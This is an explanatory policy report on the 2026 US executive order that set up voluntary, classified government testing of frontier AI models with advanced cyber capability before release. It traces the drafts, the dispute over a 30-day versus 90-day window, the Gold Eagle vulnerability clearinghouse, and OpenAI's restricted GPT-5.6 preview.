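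The White House had dismissed such reports as speculation, but two days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on the record that officials were studying a possible order. In Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he describes a process in which developers would release risky models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

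The comparison implies a strict system, because a drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it gives the Food and Drug Administration evidence and the agency approves the drug. But regulators can test a drug against its stated use. A model that writes exploits is useful to the shop's engineer and to a criminal for the same reason, so a regulator would have to judge the developer's filters and vetting as well as the model.

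That same day, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, calls this a rebuke to Hassett.

OpenAI opened the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview the next day. No published account indicates that the White House asked it to wait or to choose different users. Kahn cites press reports that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, and notes that OpenAI's expansion of Trusted Access did not get the same scrutiny. The contrast was sharper than Kahn suggests, because OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 to any paying customer since 23 April, while he writes that only Trusted Access partners could use it.

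The reason for the difference isn't public. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), the dispute began after Anthropic refused to let its products be used in autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. The dispute may have affected how officials treated Mythos, but nobody has shown that it did.

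### From approval to a voluntary window

Officials seem to have quickly dropped the idea of requiring government approval for new models, if they ever seriously planned it. On 8 May, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) cited unnamed people who said a draft order would not require such approval.

The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, describes two other ideas. An earlier draft would have required companies to give officials early access. Some officials also wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, so a company could have refused only by giving up its federal business.

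| Option | Known supporters | Evidence for their support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government approval before release | Hassett raised the idea. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters called for it | Public statements and an open letter |
| Review as a condition of government contracts | Some officials | Unnamed sources |
| First access for the government, without the power to block a release | Some officials | Unnamed sources |
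| Voluntary early access | OpenAI, Anthropic and, reportedly, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Mostly unnamed sources |
| No new review | David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and some officials | Unnamed sources |

Agencies also competed over who would run the tests. Kahn, citing the Washington Post, reports that the Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. CAISI's staff may lack access to classified information and the advanced hacking expertise found in parts of the security services. But CAISI had working relationships with the developers. On 5 May, the Commerce Department had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, though it later removed the details from its website.

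By 20 May, the main dispute was over how long the government should have a model before launch. Gold reports in *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday* that one draft gave the government 90 days, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. The New York Times gave the range as 14 to 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the National Cyber Director's office had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers on the order on 19 May.

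The length of the window would affect the testers as well as the companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubt that CAISI has the staff for a long one, and note that companies recently released six models in three months. At two a month, the government would be reviewing about six models at a time with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window, and one with a 14-day window.

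*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying it was unclear whether companies could share a model with allied governments for testing during the 90-day window. This was a practical question for OpenAI because UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5 before its release.

### The cancelled signing and the argument about China

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that the United States was leading China and that the order could hinder that lead.

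Trump publicly gave the argument about China as his reason, but who persuaded him is less certain. Several outlets, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Sacks phoned that morning to object. Axios and others said that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump before the decision. Both deny influencing it. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* quotes Musk as saying he spoke to Trump only after Trump had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor reports that the objections had support among the vice president's staff and officials at the National Economic Council, whose own director had made the comparison with drug approval.

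According to Kahn, who cites Politico, Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. He worried that American companies would then release models more slowly and that China could catch up.

How much a delay matters depends partly on the length of the American lead. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. If the lead is that long, a 90-day wait would take up between a quarter and a half of it, and a 30-day wait between a twelfth and a sixth. These are upper limits for a single model, because the wait would hold up only its release, and the developer could keep working on the next one. American customers would get better tools later, but the companies' technical lead would not necessarily shrink by the same amount.

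Frazier and Rozenshtein favoured the order, though they accepted that the delay would be a real drawback and that officials could misuse their influence over who got early access. They argued that without an agreed process, the government would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case, and that a serious attack could push it into making hasty, excessive rules.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted more control, as the Bannon letter showed. Kahn also cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns on the dangers of AI.

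### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive difference from the cancelled draft: the government's early access would last up to 30 days instead of 90. Wiles's side had won on compulsory approval, at least, and the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats her line about winners and losers almost word for word.

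The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process for "covered frontier models". It works as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of advanced cyber capability and set a threshold.
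2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government can together choose trusted partners for early access.

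The Daily Signal's sources had expected the National Cyber Director's office to write the framework. Trump instead gave the job to the three agencies and left the office with a consulting role.

The threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of how readily it complies with requests, so a test of skill alone should put GPT-5.5 and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber preview on the same side. The NSA would also have to test versions without filters, because a test of GPT-5.5 as sold could have made it look harmless. With its default filters on, it made no progress on any ExploitGym task.

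Outsiders can't check how the NSA handles this, since the tests are classified. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can volunteer to join. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. For example, if three companies scan the same compression library in the same week, the library's maintainers may receive three reports of one flaw. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning or merge the reports. This addresses the shortage of people to check and fix findings more directly than a review of new models would.

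The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. CyberScoop reports that the White House said it was already receiving information about vulnerabilities and deciding which patches should come first. Critics have questioned why the Treasury leads it, because most of the government's technical cybersecurity expertise is elsewhere. CSIS suggests the choice reflects the importance of protecting banks and Bessent's active role in the response to Mythos.

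The section on frontier models states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from using that section as their authority for such a requirement, which is narrower than a ban. Another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, Anthropic was shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department directive based on export controls.

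The order also doesn't settle what happens if the tests show a model is dangerous. The Daily Signal's sources had predicted this gap in May. Officials can warn the developer, but the order gives them no new power to stop a release.

### When the 30 days end

Law firms disagree about which release the 30-day period precedes. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes a review 30 days before developers make their models public. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) also refer to public release. Davis Wright Tremaine and A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* say the period comes before release to trusted partners.

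Davis Wright Tremaine and A&O Shearman read the order correctly. It refers to a period of up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and that clause doesn't mention public release. The same phrase was already in the leaked May draft, quoted by PPC Land (2026), but with 90 days instead of 30.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, show how the confusion may have arisen. They write that the government gets access before a developer releases a model "more broadly", which sounds like a public launch, but then explain that the next release is only to trusted partners. The order therefore implies three stages of access, first for the government, then for trusted partners, and then for everyone else. The first stage lasts at most 30 days, but the order sets no length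 for the second, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

Whether the process applies to a limited preview depends on which release the 30 days run up to. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5-Cyber to the public. If the 30 days ran up to a public launch, the period would never have begun, and OpenAI could have given the model to its chosen defenders without showing it to the government first.

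Under the actual wording, the release that counts is the one to those defenders. If the process had existed that spring, the government could have had the preview from 7 April, 30 days before OpenAI opened it to them and 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 itself. With the 90 days in the cancelled draft, access could have begun on 6 February, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex. A 90-day window would have seriously constrained a company that had gone from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5-Cyber in three months.

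Trump signed the order 26 days after the preview opened, and the agencies had until 1 August to design the process. The order therefore covered neither the preview nor the full GPT-5.5-Cyber released on 22 June. For later models, it's unclear whether OpenAI's vetted customers would count as "trusted partners", because the order doesn't define the term. OpenAI could argue that it means only partners chosen together with the government. But that reading would let a company give a model to thousands of its own vetted users before the government saw it, which would defeat much of the purpose of early access.

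### How voluntary the process became

The White House tried these ideas with OpenAI before the agencies had finished the framework. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

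OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved each of them. In a statement quoted in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI had not expected officials to approve individual customers. It objected that such a process kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", and said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

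OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the limited preview, the order's second stage, which delayed public access by another 13 days. The order's three stages took about six weeks in total.

An unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts can be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for approval, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company described its cooperation as voluntary. But the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's models off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate.

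This gives some support to Sacks's fear that voluntary review would work like a licence. It fits Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning at least as well, because officials and OpenAI were negotiating case by case before the promised process existed. Clear rules might have spared OpenAI the surprise about customer approval, but they might also have made such approval routine.

The lawyers expected this kind of pressure. Levi and colleagues note that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. A&O Shearman also thinks participation may be less voluntary in practice than on paper.

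The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the AI framework on time but wouldn't disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios reported that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that officials from several offices would take part. It was still unclear who counted as a trusted partner and whether foreign governments could qualify.

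Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the lack of binding rules that week. In CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), he argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials completed it. The pace of change is a good reason not to write one model's test scores into law, but a weaker argument against a lasting requirement to submit models for testing, since the agencies could update the tests as they can under the voluntary framework.

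The White House added commitments in the autumn, again without requiring a licence. On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, and on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for audits.
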